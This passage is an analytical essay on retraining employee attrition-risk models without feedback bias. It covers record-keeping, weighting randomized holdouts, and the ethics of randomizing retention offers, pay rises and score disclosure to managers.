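A company that retrains its model on ordinary records will mix the effects of earlier scores with the risks it wants to predict. Wisconsin refits its models every year on the five latest groups of pupils with known outcomes. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and schools already had scores for the last three of those years. If tutoring had prevented bad outcomes for many pupils of a certain kind, the new model would wrongly score similar pupils as low-risk.

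To avoid this, an employer needs to store the following for each person at the time of each score:

- the inputs as they stood that day, the score and the version of the model
- whether a manager could see the score, and whether the manager opened it
- the probability with which any lottery assigned the person to disclosure or an offer, and the result
- every raise, transfer, course or career conversation that followed, with its date
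- the date and kind of any departure

The simplest way to retrain the model is to use only people whose scores the company hid at random. If it hid scores for 10 per cent of flagged staff and 50 per cent of unflagged staff, it should count each flagged person in this group ten times and each unflagged person twice, so that the training data has the same proportions of flagged and unflagged staff as the whole workforce.

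Using everyone who happened not to get an offer is much riskier. Suppose a model flags 200 people. Managers make offers to the 100 they value, whose risk of leaving without an offer is 10 per cent, and none to the other 100, whose risk is 30 per cent. A model trained on those without an offer would learn a risk of 30 per cent for flagged staff, when the true average without offers is 20 per cent. Recording the offers doesn't fix this unless the company also recorded why managers made them. Making offers at random avoids the problem, and Kim and Perdomo's method depends on random offers.

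A model fitted to pooled historical data may also fail if a past intervention ends or expands, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns. If a company abolished its retention bonus, for example, its old model would predict too few departures. The EU AI Act's feedback-loop clause covers only systems that keep learning after release, so a company that uses a fixed model may have to impose this record-keeping on itself.

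### Objections to experimenting on staff

Employees can't easily refuse to take part in their employer's experiment, and many would object if they found out about it later. The usual reply is that a company that shows scores to every manager is also experimenting on its staff, but without a comparison group that could reveal the harm. That is a good argument for running a trial instead of an untested launch, but it doesn't justify keeping the trial secret. The argument fails if the company could simply not use the scores.

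The existing trials met some of the conditions for consent. A University of Chicago ethics committee approved the interview experiment, and Jabarian and Henkel registered its design publicly. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and they knew that a human would decide. But applicants who knew this had not necessarily agreed to be in an experiment, and those who need the job may not feel free to hang up. The New York students could stop the text messages by replying with one word. An employer could let staff opt out of all scoring without telling their managers who had done so. If many opted out, the results would apply only to those who stayed in.

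Another objection, that a trial denies help to half the people who need it, is persuasive if the company already knows that the help works and can afford it for everyone. Usually the company doesn't know how well the offer works or for whom, and has money for only some of the staff. If it has 100 offers for 200 flagged people, a lottery is at least as fair as letting managers choose their favourites. If the offer works, the company can extend it to the other 100 a year later.

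Randomising pay rises is harder to defend, because two people doing the same job would earn different amounts by chance. This could breach equal-pay rules if the draw happened to favour men. It could also bias the trial's result. If colleagues who got no rise found out and their leaving rate went from 20 to 23 per cent, a rise that had no effect on those who received it would seem to prevent three resignations for every 100 people offered it. Randomising whole sites reduces both problems but requires a larger sample. Testing career conversations or training instead of pay rises also reduces both.

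Choosing who gets a raise by treatment effect creates a fairness problem that would remain after the trial. The people a raise would persuade to stay are often those with good options elsewhere, so loyal staff, and staff who can't move because of a sick parent or a visa, would earn less for the same work. An employer can refuse to target pay this way even if the trial shows it would save money.

Trials that show managers the scores are the riskiest for employees, because some managers may give up on the people the model flags. No company should order managers to neglect anyone in order to measure the effect. It can first run the model without showing anyone the scores, and drop it if the forecasts are poor. Otherwise, it can then show the scores only to managers it has trained to respond with help. It should also check every month whether flagged staff are still getting courses and promotions,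 and hide the scores again if they are not.
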